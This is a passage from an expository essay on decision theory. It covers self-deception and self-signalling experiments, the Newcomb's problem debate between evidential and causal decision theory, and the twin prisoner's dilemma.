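Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students who denied trying had deceived themselves in a strong sense, believing that they had not tried but also, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, calls the experiment elegant but rejects the second belief as unnecessary. On his account, the students wanted healthy hearts, and this desire led them both to change how long they stayed in the water and to believe that they weren't doing so on purpose. He compares them to a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love, but who sincerely thinks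 she just wants to be a lawyer. Her desire for their love can explain what she does without her believing, at any level, that it is her reason.

This mistake is also easy to make with pain because, as Quattrone and Tversky pointed out, most people think they can't control their pain thresholds. A student who believes this will naturally conclude that any change in her threshold came from her body.

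Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that Mele attributes a lot to motivation. In ordinary wishful thinking, a person gives too much weight to evidence she likes, but the students had to produce the evidence themselves. To do that, something in them had to keep track of how long they would have lasted without trying and how long they needed to last. This is a fair point, but a person can keep track of something without having a belief about it. Someone catching a ball adjusts to its speed without having any opinion about what the speed is. It matters more to the dispute between the two decision theories that the students who denied trying did not take their effort into account when they interpreted the result.

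*Effort denial in self-deception* describes this without two contradictory beliefs. A person can divide her confidence between two explanations of what she did: that she chose it freely, or that something outside her conscious control produced it. She can then shift her confidence towards whichever suits her. In one of the paper's experiments, women changed how much pain they tolerated when this was supposed to indicate their future skin quality, but their judgments of how much effort they had made moved in the opposite direction. The same pattern appeared when people searched for hidden pictures and believed that their performance was linked to self-control.

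People can deceive themselves in this way only if the situation leaves some doubt about what they did. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested this in four experiments that asked people to track dots on a screen as fast as possible. Some people were also told that speed was a sign of above-average intelligence, and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. The researchers gave feedback on performance in either vague words or exact values, and found self-deception only when the feedback was vague.

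Sloman and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing observation from intervention, as in watching a barometer's needle versus pushing it. Someone who deliberately slows down has intervened, so her speed is no longer strong evidence of her intelligence. But if she can treat her speed as something she merely observed, she can still take it as a sign. Vague feedback allows this, whereas an exact figure makes it harder to overlook that she could have gone faster.

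### How a sign loses its value

The students who admitted trying were right to be less impressed by their results. Imagine that 1,000 people take a test in which lasting a full minute in the water is a sign of a healthy heart, and that 500 of them have healthy hearts. Without special effort, 400 of the healthy people and 100 of the unhealthy ones would last the minute. Now suppose that some or all of the other 500 force themselves to last, and that the healthy and unhealthy people among them are equally likely to do so.

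| Of those who would have given up | People who last the minute | People who give up |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody forces it | 500, of whom 400 (80%) are healthy | 500, of whom 100 (20%) are healthy |
| Half force it | 750, of whom 450 (60%) are healthy | 250, of whom 50 (20%) are healthy |
| All force it | 1,000, of whom 500 (50%) are healthy | Nobody |

The more people force themselves to last the minute, the weaker the evidence that lasting gives of a healthy heart. If everyone forces it, a person who lasts should be as confident that she is healthy as she was before the test. But giving up is just as bad a sign in the middle row as in the top one, because the people who still give up are a representative sample of those who would have given up without forcing it.

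A person usually has evidence that the table leaves out. If she feels the pain become unbearable at forty seconds and stays in for another twenty because she wants the good result, she has already learned what she can from the test. Based on the top row, her confidence that she is healthy would be 80%, but she belongs with the people who would have given up without the extra effort, only 20% of whom are healthy. Prelec and Bodner mention the philosophical worry that acting to get good news might invalidate the news. In this example, acting that way completely invalidates the news, provided that she notices what she is doing.

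### Good news as part of the payoff

Prelec (2011) calls analysis "neo-Calvinist" if it looks at what a decision reveals instead of its direct consequences. The term also fits a model of individual choice that he developed with Ronit Bodner in the 1990s. They call an act self-signalling if a person performs it to get good news about her character or prospects, even though the act affects neither.

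They think such acts are common. Going without a plate of biscuits once doesn't make anyone slim, and a single run doesn't make anyone fit, but either can be a welcome sign of willpower. A drink before noon can be an unwelcome sign of a drinking problem. A small act can reveal as much as a larger one with greater consequences. In one of their examples, someone who takes a dollar from the collection plate when nobody is looking learns that he is a thief just as surely as if he had taken all the money.

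In the model, a person has some trait *θ* that she cares about but can't discover by introspection. Although she doesn't know what it is, it influences what she does. If she chooses *x*, her total utility is

$$u(x,\theta) + \lambda\left[\sum_{t} v(t)\,p(t \text{ given } x) - \sum_{t} v(t)\,p(t)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary satisfaction she gets from *x*, which depends on the trait she actually has. The bracket is the pleasure or pain of what the choice reveals, and it compares how she feels about herself after the choice with how she felt before it. In the bracket, *t* runs over the traits she might have, *v*(*t*) is how pleased she would be to discover that she had trait *t*, and *p* is her credence. The number *λ* measures how much this pleasure or pain matters to her.

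To use the formula, one has to know what she would infer from each choice. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec consider two possibilities. She may take her acts at face value, interpreting them as though she had cared only about ordinary satisfaction, or she may be fully aware of her motive and allow for having also wanted the good news.

Prelec and Bodner illustrate the model with a man called Tom, who has the chance of a casual sexual encounter. His temptation is the sum of his general appetite for such encounters and the attraction on this occasion. Each can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and Tom can't tell how much of the temptation comes from each. Suppose the encounter has ordinary drawbacks of 0.5. If he cared only about those, he would indulge whenever the temptation was greater than 0.5, and he would abstain one time in eight. But he doesn't want to be a man with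 a strong appetite. Suppose that raising his estimate of his appetite by 0.1 reduces his satisfaction as much as adding 0.1 to the drawbacks would.

If Tom takes his behaviour at face value, he infers from abstaining that the temptation was below 0.5. He would then expect his appetite to be 0.17 on average if he abstained and 0.55 if he indulged. The difference of 0.38 gives him another reason to abstain, so he now indulges only if the temptation is greater than 0.88, and abstains 39% of the time.

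If he is fully aware of his motive, he knows that he sometimes abstains when strongly tempted. Abstaining is therefore weaker evidence of a low appetite, but indulging is stronger evidence of a high one, since it takes more to make him give in. The threshold settles at about 0.84, where he estimates his appetite at 0.28 if he abstains and 0.62 if he indulges. The difference of 0.34 is added to the original threshold of 0.5. He abstains 35% of the time.

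Awareness therefore removes very little of Tom's motive, even though it makes the good news less good. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec give a more extreme example, a doctoral student who has made no progress for years but keeps announcing that she will finish her dissertation on schedule. She may not believe this at all, but she would believe herself if she said she wouldn't finish, so she repeats the announcement to avoid hearing herself say that.

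Other economists have reached similar conclusions without dividing a person into one part that acts and another that interprets. In models by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, a person's earlier self influences what her later self believes, for example by suppressing information or by counting on her later self to remember what she did but forget why. The later self is then like an outside observer, who sees the act but not the motive.

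### Guessing at Korean characters

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested whether people will give up money for this kind of good news. They showed 100 Korean characters to 85 Princeton students, none of whom had any familiarity with the characters, and asked whether each one looked more male or more female. A classification counted as correct, and earned two cents, if it matched the majority opinion of an earlier group. The students got no feedback.

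The students then saw the same characters again in a different order. This time they guessed whether each character would be male or female before it appeared, then classified it again after seeing it. Each correct guess and each correct classification earned two cents. A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a character that looked female could admit that the guess was wrong or decide that the character looked male after all. Changing the classification couldn't make the guess correct, because the earlier group's opinion had already determined the right answer, but it could make the student feel that things were going well.

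For some students, a $40 bonus also went to the three with the most accurate classifications in the second round. For others, it went to the three with the most accurate guesses. Since the order was random, guessing well was a matter of luck. The second group therefore had more reason to want to believe their guesses were right, but were no more able to guess accurately.

When the bonus depended on classification, the students changed their original answer to agree with the guess on 18.3% of trials, and changed it to disagree with the guess on 11.7%. When it depended on guessing, the figures were 23.4% and 8.6%. Careless errors should have gone in both directions about equally often. When each student's changes were tested separately, 53% of the students in the first group and 73% in the second showed a statistically significant bias towards confirming guesses, compared with the roughly 5%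 expected by chance alone.

Some of the bias may have had nothing to do with wanting good news. A person who has just pressed the key for "male" may be more inclined to see a male character. But this should have affected both groups. The students with the classification bonus don't seem to have just been more careful either, because the two groups repeated their original answers about equally often, on 70% and 68% of trials. The bonus changed the direction in which students departed from their original answers.

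The students with the strongest bias had been the most accurate in the first round, with 66.2% of their classifications correct, but this fell to 62.8% in the second. At two cents a character they lost very little money, so the experiment shows that people will pay a little for good news, but not whether they would pay much more.

It also gives some evidence about whether the good news worked. Students with a moderate bias became more confident after confirming a guess. Those with the strongest bias, who confirmed about three guesses in four on average, did not, though they became slightly less confident after admitting a wrong guess. They also confirmed their guesses unusually quickly. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think these students were at some level aware of what they were doing, like the doctoral student with her dissertation. It is believable to be right 60% of the time by luck, but not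 80%. The explanation fits the model well, but the researchers did not measure awareness directly, and the groups were small (20 moderately biased students and 30 strongly biased ones).

A shopping study by Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch, reported by Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, supports the same conclusion. People were willing to pay relatively more for virtuous food, such as apples, when the alternatives included things like cookies. Choosing an apple is a sign of self-control only when less healthy foods are available.

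### What the two theories say about it

These experiments describe what people do, and people may be mistaken to do it. But some of this behavior is rational even under causal decision theory, which doesn't restrict what a person may care about. If she cares about feeling reassured, an act that reassures her causes something she wants.

Suppose a student in the cold-water test doesn't notice that she is trying. She would be 80% confident that her heart was healthy if she lasted the minute, and 20% confident if she gave up. A healthy heart is worth 1,000 to her, the extra pain is worth −5, and feeling reassured is worth 10 in itself. For an evidentialist, lasting the minute is better by 0.6 × 1,000 + 10 − 5, which is 605. For a causalist, it is better by 10 − 5, which is 5. Both tell her to keep her arm in the water, but the causalist's only reason is the feeling of reassurance, while the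 evidentialist also counts the healthy heart. If the extra pain were worth −50, the evidentialist would still tell her to endure it, but the causalist would tell her to stop.

The cold-water experiment can't show which of these calculations is closer to what the students were doing, because either could justify a little extra pain. Telling them apart would require measuring how much pain people would accept for a result they would never learn. A causalist would accept none, since a result can't reassure people who never learn it.

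The causalist can more easily approve of Tom, because he makes no mistake about himself. When he is fully aware of his motive, he concludes about his appetite exactly what the evidence supports. He abstains partly because indulging would cause him to learn something he would rather not know. Cashman and Prelec similarly suggest, in *Causality and Self-Signaling in Economic Games*, that apparently irrational behaviour in experimental games may be sensible once the payoff includes the value of receiving a signal from oneself.

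The student's reassurance depends on her not noticing that she forced the result, so she can't knowingly follow the advice and get the full benefit. A causalist who values the feeling also has to count the false belief's other effects. For example, someone who is wrongly convinced that her heart is healthy may put off seeing a doctor.

If a student knows that she has reached her limit and is keeping her arm in the cold water only because enduring it is a sign of a healthy heart, the tickle defence applies. Evidentialists and causalists should then both advise her to take her arm out, unless she enjoys the challenge.

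So the experiments don't show that people are natural evidentialists. In other experiments, Hagmayer and Sloman found that people asked what someone should do usually treat the choice as an intervention. They recommend an act more often when told that it causes a benefit than when told that a common cause produces both the act and the benefit. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also warn against confusing their model with evidential decision theory. In their model, Tom's actual appetite affects his choice even though he doesn't know how strong it is. An evidentialist calculation uses only his credences about his appetite, so it would give two men with the same credences and values the same advice, even if their appetites differed.

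## Newcomb's problem, a choice that has been predicted

If people notice that they are forcing themselves to endure cold water, they can no longer take their endurance as a sign of a healthy heart. In Newcomb's problem, a person's choice remains a sign even if she makes it just to get good news, because someone has already predicted that choice. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced it to philosophers.

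A woman sees two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Yesterday, a predictor forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. In Nozick's version, the predictor has never been wrong about her, as far as she knows, and has often been right about other people in the same situation, many of them similar to her. She knows all this when she chooses.

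| | He predicted one box | He predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### How reliable the predictor has to be

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that every dollar is worth the same to her. The news values are

$$V(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

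$$V(\text{both}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

and an evidentialist tells her to take one box. A causalist uses her present credence that the million is there. If this is *m*, then

$$U(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,m$$

$$U(\text{both}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,m + 1{,}000$$

and taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *m* is. The predictor finished his work yesterday, so the chance that the opaque box is full is now either 0 or 1. Her credence that it is full is 0.99 on the assumption that she takes one box and 0.01 on the assumption that she takes both, but neither choice would put money in the box or remove it.

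The two theories disagree even if the predictor is much less accurate than this. If he is right with probability *r*, one-boxing has a news value of 1,000,000*r*, and two-boxing has a news value of 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *r*). One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000*r* is more than 1,001,000, or *r* is more than 0.5005. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis states the condition without assuming that the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxing has the higher news value if her credence that the million is there is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

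Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, considers a predictor who is right 51% of the time. One-boxing then has a news value of $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000. An acquaintance might manage 51%, so the disagreement can arise without a science-fiction predictor. It arises at such low accuracy because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If the opaque box could hold only $2,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time for one-boxing to have the higher news value.

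Borchert also doubts that the woman has any precise credence *m* for the causalist to use. Suppose she knows from the predictor's record in 10,000 earlier games how often the box was full for one-boxers and for two-boxers, but doesn't know which kind of person she is. Borchert compares her to someone who knows that a box of coloured balls contains exactly three blue ones, one of which has a red spot. If he draws a blue ball, his credence that it has a spot should be one third, but before drawing he has no basis for any precise credence that the ball will have a spot. Without a value for *m*, she can't calculate *U* for either choice. The causalist can still appeal to dominance, since taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column of the table.

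In letters discussed in Scientific American (1974), many readers objected to this use of dominance. They thought dominance applies only if the contents of the box are probabilistically independent of the choice, and they aren't. This is the evidentialist's version of the principle, so the objection assumes the view it was meant to support.

### How the case differs from a gene

With Fisher's imaginary gene, an evidentialist could justify smoking by noticing her urge to smoke or by doubting that the survey applied to her. Both replies are harder to use in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor forecasts the woman's final choice, not an urge she might resist. If the extra $1,000 tempts her and she decides to resist, a good predictor will have expected that. His record also comes from people who, like her, knew about him and could think before choosing.

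Her choice therefore reveals her own way of deciding. Her type is whatever the predictor detected about how she would reason, which may include the decision theory she finds convincing. If he can tell that she is a committed causalist, he will leave the box empty. So finding the causalist's argument convincing is bad news for anyone about to play, although this doesn't show that the argument is flawed.

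### Why causalists aren't rich

One-boxers sometimes ask causalists why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Imagine that 10,000 people play, half take one box, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

| | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 4,950 people get $1,000,000 | 50 people get nothing |
| Take both boxes | 50 people get $1,001,000 | 4,950 people get $1,000 |

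The one-boxers average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000. Everyone, including the causalists, could have predicted this before the game, so evidentialists think it is perverse to join the poorer group.

Causalists reply that we should compare people who had the same opportunities. Among people whose opaque box was full, two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among people whose box was empty. One-boxers did better overall because most of them had a full box, which was not their doing. On this view, the predictor pays people for being a certain type and not for what they do. If one of the 4,950 two-boxers with an empty box had taken only that box, she would have left with nothing. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, says that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because "reward" suggests that the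 irrational act brings in the money.

The taunt also applies to the smoking gene. On the earlier figures, 41% of smokers and 14% of abstainers get cancer, so the abstainers could ask the smokers why they aren't healthy. Few people think this is a good reason to give up a harmless pleasure. An evidentialist might answer that abstainers are no healthier than smokers who feel the same urge, whereas the woman facing the boxes may notice nothing about herself that would make one-boxing and two-boxing equally good news. This answer lets an evidentialist treat the two cases differently, but it won't persuade a causalist, who doesn't think it matters whether she notices such a thing.

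Comparing two anglers' skill by their catches is fair only if their lakes were equally well stocked. Causalists and evidentialists apply different standards of fairness to Newcomb's problem, and each side's standard favours its own choice. Causalists think one-boxers and two-boxers are fishing in different lakes. Evidentialists think the comparison is fair if the players had the same evidence before they chose, and they count a full box as part of the expected return from one-boxing.

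Lewis had hoped to show that even evidentialists must accept the causalist's reply that a predictor can make irrational people rich, but he concluded that he couldn't. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million only for people he expects to make the choice with the lower news value. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing is excellent evidence of a million, which gives it the higher news value, a contradiction. The same contradiction arises if the choice is two-boxing. If the two choices are tied, he never leaves a million, and two-boxing is better by $1,000, so they aren't tied. No such predictor is possible. An evidentialist can therefore consistently say that people who are irrational by evidentialist standards never get rich except by surprise. Lewis called the result a standoff.

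Someone suggested to Lewis that this predictor would be possible if the player was already certain she would take both boxes. Her credence in one-boxing would be zero, so its news value would be undefined and the proof wouldn't apply. Lewis replied that a person who is certain what she will do is no longer deliberating.

Causalists have since tried to justify *U* more directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Bacon showed in 2022 that only causal decision theory maximizes the expectation of an act's actual value. Roughly, the actual value of one-boxing is how good the result would in fact be if she took one box. She can't see into the box, so she doesn't know this value, but she knows that the actual value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher. So if she wants to choose the act with the highest actual value, she should take both boxes. This clarifies what a causalist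 is estimating, but an evidentialist can deny that actual value in this sense should guide her choice.

*Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether a two-boxer has any intelligible aim. Once she thinks she will take both boxes, she expects to get only $1,000. The only aim that could justify her choice is to get more than she would by taking one box, and the paper denies that this aim is good enough. But it seems to be an ordinary aim, like that of someone who compares prices before buying a coat because she wants to pay less than she would have paid elsewhere.

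Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, doubts that intuitions about ordinary decisions can settle which theory is right, because the two theories normally favor the same choice. He prefers evidentialism partly because it is simpler, and he objects that causalists have an arbitrary bias about time and separate what a person ought to do from what she ought to hope for. Two-boxers accept this separation, since they hope to find that they are one-boxers but still take both boxes.

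Some people who would otherwise take both boxes change their minds if the predictor is certain to be right, because the choice then seems to be between a million and a thousand. The causalist Howard Sobel disagreed, because a chooser who takes one box is certain to get a million but would have got $1,001,000 if she had taken both. Lewis describes the difference using two kinds of conditional. One-boxers are persuaded by "If I take one box, I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers are persuaded by the thought that if they took only one box, they would be $1,000 poorer than they will be after taking both.

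### A game in which evidentialists end up poorer

If the argument from riches worked, it should also work against evidentialists in any game where they predictably do worse. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes one. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows it only to the player, who then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon hears the announcement and tries to guess how the coin landed. He has already predicted, almost infallibly, what the player would announce after heads and what she would announce after tails. If the announcement gives him no information, or surprises him, he guesses at random. The player's payoffs are

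| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, and she says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, and she says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, and she says Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, she should obviously say Up. Suppose the coin lands tails. If the demon predicted she would say Up after tails too, he guesses at random, so she can expect 34 from Up and 22 from Down. If he predicted Down, he will take Up to mean heads and Down to mean tails, so Up gets her 40 and Down gets her 44. An evidentialist assumes the demon has predicted her choice correctly, so she compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and says Down.

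Causalists disagree among themselves about this choice, because which act is better depends on what the demon predicted. Some would also choose Down. A version of causal decision theory that Gallow defends compares the acts by the sum of their two payoffs, 74 for Up and 66 for Down, so it recommends Up.

The evidentialist gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's theory says Up every time, so the demon learns nothing and always guesses at random. She averages 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall. In this case, unlike in Newcomb's problem, the evidentialist ends up with less money on average.

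An evidentialist could answer that among people who have seen tails, those who say Down do better, getting 44 rather than 34. Evidentialists lose overall because saying Down after tails reveals the result when the coin lands heads. This is true, but it requires the argument from riches to compare only people who have the same evidence when they choose, a standard causalists don't accept. Weatherson also points out that which group is richer depends on the payoff of 400. If it were less than 60 (but still positive), evidentialists would be richer on average, although this payoff is irrelevant to what anyone should say after tails. He concludes that average riches show which theory it would have been best to adopt in advance, and that evidentialists can't coherently use them to decide which act is rational now.

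Ian Wells had described a two-stage game in which evidentialists do worse, because they pay in the first stage to restrict what they can do in the second. Arif Ahmed, an evidentialist, replied that evidentialists and causalists don't face equivalent situations in this game, since they expect different things of their later selves. Weatherson thinks this reply would also rule out the original taunt, because a causalist facing the two boxes expects the opaque one to be empty, while an evidentialist expects it to be full. In Weatherson's own game, players who have seen tails don't differ in this way.

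### The act, the disposition and the preparation

Some of the appeal of one-boxing may come from mixing up three questions: which act is rational after the predictor has filled the boxes, which disposition is best to have, and what a person should do if she hears about the game before the predictor makes his prediction.

Evidentialists and causalists agree that it is worth becoming a one-boxer before the prediction is made. Suppose she signs a contract today to pay a friend $2,000 if she takes both boxes tomorrow, and the predictor will learn of it before he decides. The contract makes one-boxing more profitable whatever the box contains, so signing it causes him to expect one-boxing and fill the box. If he remains right 99% of the time, then by both *U* and *V* becoming a one-boxer is worth $990,000 and remaining a two-boxer is worth $11,000. A causalist should therefore pay up to $979,000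 for a reliable way to become a one-boxer before he makes his prediction, and nothing afterwards.

They can also agree that a disposition to one-box is worth having if a predictor is likely to examine her. They disagree about whether this makes the act rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry suggests that a causalist can approve of the disposition while holding that the act it leads to is irrational. On this view, a two-boxer who had time to prepare and didn't may have made a mistake, but she can no longer undo it, and she is right to take both boxes.

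The philosopher David Gauthier held instead that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, an online essay, sets out counterarguments inspired by Derek Parfit. In one, a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities are above some minimum. It would be in a person's interest to fall below the minimum, but what she then did wouldn't be rational. This shows that a disposition can benefit a person without making every act that comes from it rational, but it doesn't show that one-boxing is irrational.

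*Disposition-Based Decision Theory* defends a revised version of Gauthier's view. It accepts that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either this theory or causal decision theory, but argues that judging acts by dispositions fits better with what people use the notion of rationality for.

Many one-boxers may be thinking about commitment rather than news value. After teaching the problem to undergraduates, Schwarz reported that few of the one-boxers were evidentialists. Many of these one-boxers agreed that their reasoning would also lead them to leave the $1,000 behind if both boxes were transparent. An evidentialist would take both boxes in that case.

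### Deliberation as learning one's own inclination

Eells applied the tickle defence to this problem and concluded that evidentialists should take both boxes too. Here the woman would need to know her own beliefs and desires instead of an urge. This self-knowledge, called a metatickle, could screen off her choice from the contents of the box. Jeffrey also thought that a choice should depend on the credences and desires a person has at the end of deliberation. If she has learned that she is inclined to take both boxes, she should already expect the opaque one to be empty, and she will learn nothing more by taking both.

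Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that Eells and Jeffrey didn't explain how deliberation would get her to this point. Skyrms had tried to model deliberation as a series of small updates. Thinking about the boxes makes her more confident that she will choose one way, which is evidence about what the predictor did. That evidence changes how good each choice looks to her, which changes her confidence again.

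Let *p* be her credence that she will end up taking both boxes. Skyrms assumed that *p* rises when two-boxing has the higher news value and falls when one-boxing does. He also assumed that her choice gives her less evidence about the box as she becomes more certain what she will choose, so the gap between her credence in the million given one-boxing and her credence in it given two-boxing shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

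To put figures on this, suppose that the gap is 0.98 when *p* is 0.5, and that

$$\text{gap} = 3.92\,p\,(1-p)$$

She starts out undecided. The gap is far above Lewis's threshold of 0.001, so one-boxing has the higher news value and *p* falls. When *p* reaches about 0.00026, the gap has shrunk to 0.001 and the two choices are equally good. If *p* fell any further, two-boxing would look better and *p* would rise again. So *p* stays at that value, and she remains almost sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She would become certain of taking both boxes only if she started out more than about 99.97% confident that she would.

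Eells replied by adding an urgency to act, which would push her out of indecision. Huttegger doesn't think this reconciles the two theories, because urgency isn't part of the beliefs and values that evidential decision theory uses. He instead drops Skyrms's assumption that the gap closes only as she becomes certain of her choice. As she learns more about her beliefs and desires, the gap should keep shrinking even while she is undecided, and even when the two choices look equally good. She has no reason to stop thinking then if her choice could still tell her something.

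Suppose each round of reflection halves the gap, starting from 0.98. One-boxing has the higher news value for the first nine rounds. After the tenth, the gap is 0.00096, below the threshold, and she begins to lean towards taking both boxes. Huttegger shows that in models of this general kind she ends up certain that she will take both. In one version, she also becomes certain that the opaque box is empty whatever she does, so she takes both and expects $1,000. An evidentialist agrees with the causalist if she finishes deliberating, but not if she has to choose after nine rounds.

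Lewis had objected that people don't always know their own minds well enough for this. Huttegger answers that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that less than ideal people would also find it hard to work out the causal relationships that a causalist needs. But he accepts that the gap may not close if the woman believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. For instance, the predictor may have noticed that she tends to change her mind at the last moment when she is tired, which she wouldn't discover however long she reflected on her beliefs and desires.

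The predictor's 99% record doesn't by itself show that he has such an advantage. Just before she acts, her own forecast of what she will do is probably at least as good as his. An evidentialist's advice depends on what she should believe if she surprises herself. Suppose she is nearly certain that she will take both boxes, but then takes only one. If the predictor relied on the same beliefs and desires she knows about, he will have been surprised too, and that box will be empty. If he saw something she missed, it may be full. Since the threshold is only 0.001, a slight advantage over her would be enough for an evidentialist to recommend taking one box.

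Huttegger says a person acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her credences, her values and a decision rule she accepts. Someone who thinks the predictor has hidden information about her must doubt that she is acting with integrity, and Huttegger regards this as a special and uncomfortable position. It may be less special than he suggests, since most people have been wrong about what they would do. He notes that a causalist could be in the same position, and might take both boxes without believing that her reasons alone determine her choice. Frank Ramsey went further and held that a person's present choice can never give her evidence about the past. This is close to Huw Price's reading of the problem.

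### How philosophers answer

According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, Nozick wrote in 1969 that almost everyone found the answer obvious, but that people "seem to divide almost evenly" over what it was. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020. Both surveys asked, "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" (*The Survey questions*, 2009; *Survey questions*, 2020). Respondents could accept an answer or lean towards it.

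| | Two boxes | One box | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, philosophy faculty (931 people) | 31.4% | 21.3% | 47.4% |
| 2020, everyone who answered (1,071) | 39.0% | 31.2% | 30.8% |
| 2020, departments comparable to those of 2009 (470) | 43% | 28% | |
| 2020, decision theorists (48) | 73% | 21% | |

Opinion seems to have hardly changed between 2009 and 2020. Among those who took a side, 60% favoured two boxes in 2009. In 2020 the figure was about 56% for everyone and about 61% for the comparable departments, whose figures come from *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post. The top two rows don't show that both answers became more popular, because the two surveys counted responses differently. The 2009 results use the same 931 people for every question, so "other" includes those who skipped this one or didn't know the problem. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 leave such people out,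 and there were 714 of them, compared with 44 for a question about normative ethics. Respondents in 2020 could also choose more than one answer.

Respondents aren't told how reliable the predictor is or asked for their reasons. One-boxers might be evidentialists or might agree with Schwarz's students about commitment, and two-boxers might be causalists or evidentialists whom Eells convinced. So the figures don't show how many philosophers accept each theory.

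The large majority for taking both boxes among decision theorists is more interesting, because they know the arguments best and because polls of people outside philosophy tend to lean slightly towards one box. But that majority is only about 35 people, 73% of the 48 decision theorists surveyed. Studying the arguments may have led them to take both boxes, or people who already found causal reasoning convincing may have been more likely to specialize in decision theory. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right.

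## Voting and cooperating because similar people will do the same

Newcomb's problem needs a predictor, but a similar problem can arise without one when two people think alike. Each person's choice is then evidence of what the other will choose, even if neither can influence the other.

The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, describes two prisoners who cannot communicate. If neither confesses, each gets one year in prison, and if both confess, each gets nine. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does. But if both reason this way, each gets nine years instead of the one year they would have got if neither had confessed.

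### A dilemma with a psychological twin

Nozick's 1969 paper on the two boxes also discussed a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Suppose a woman and her twin brother have always reasoned the same way. Each must either cooperate (stay silent, in the original story) or defect. She cares only about her own score.

| | Her brother cooperates | Her brother defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
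| She defects | 4 | 1 |

Let *m* be her credence that her brother will do the same as she does, and suppose that it is the same on the assumption of either act. The news values are

$$V(\text{cooperate}) = 3m$$

$$V(\text{defect}) = m + 4(1-m) = 4 - 3m$$

so cooperating has the higher news value if *m* is more than two thirds. If *m* is 0.9, cooperating gets 2.7 and defecting 1.3. A causalist uses her present credence that her brother will cooperate. If this is *c*, then

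$$U(\text{cooperate}) = 3c$$

$$U(\text{defect}) = 4c + (1-c) = 3c + 1$$

and defecting is better by 1 whatever *c* is. Her choice does not affect her brother's chance of cooperating. It affects only how confident she should be that he will.

Two evidentialist twins will therefore probably get 3 each, and two causalist twins 1 each. Causalists can reply, as they did about the two boxes, that either evidentialist would have got 4 by defecting.

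### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. In his version, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and gets a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand. Neither can affect whether he gets his own million. Newcomb's problem is the same except that the million depends on a prediction that the player will leave the thousand.

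Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction doesn't have to come first, because it only matters that the player can't influence it. Nobody has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that could be used to predict the choice. One such process is to put a replica of the player in the same situation and see what the replica does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom copy or a pattern in a computer, and it doesn't have to be very accurate. The other prisoner is a rough replica because he is in the same predicament as the player.

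How rough can the replica be? Lewis takes the player's credence that the replica will match him if he takes the thousand, and his credence that it will match him if he leaves it, and averages the two. The theories disagree if this average is more than

$$\frac{1+r}{2}$$

where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. For a thousand and a million dollars, this is the familiar 0.5005. The formula also gives the twins' threshold. Defecting adds 1 to the woman's score and her brother's cooperation adds 3, so *r* is one third and the threshold is two thirds.

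Lewis would take the thousand in both problems, but his argument doesn't depend on that. He wanted to answer people who dismiss Newcomb's problem because nobody meets such a predictor. Prisoner's dilemmas are common, and many involve people who think somewhat alike.

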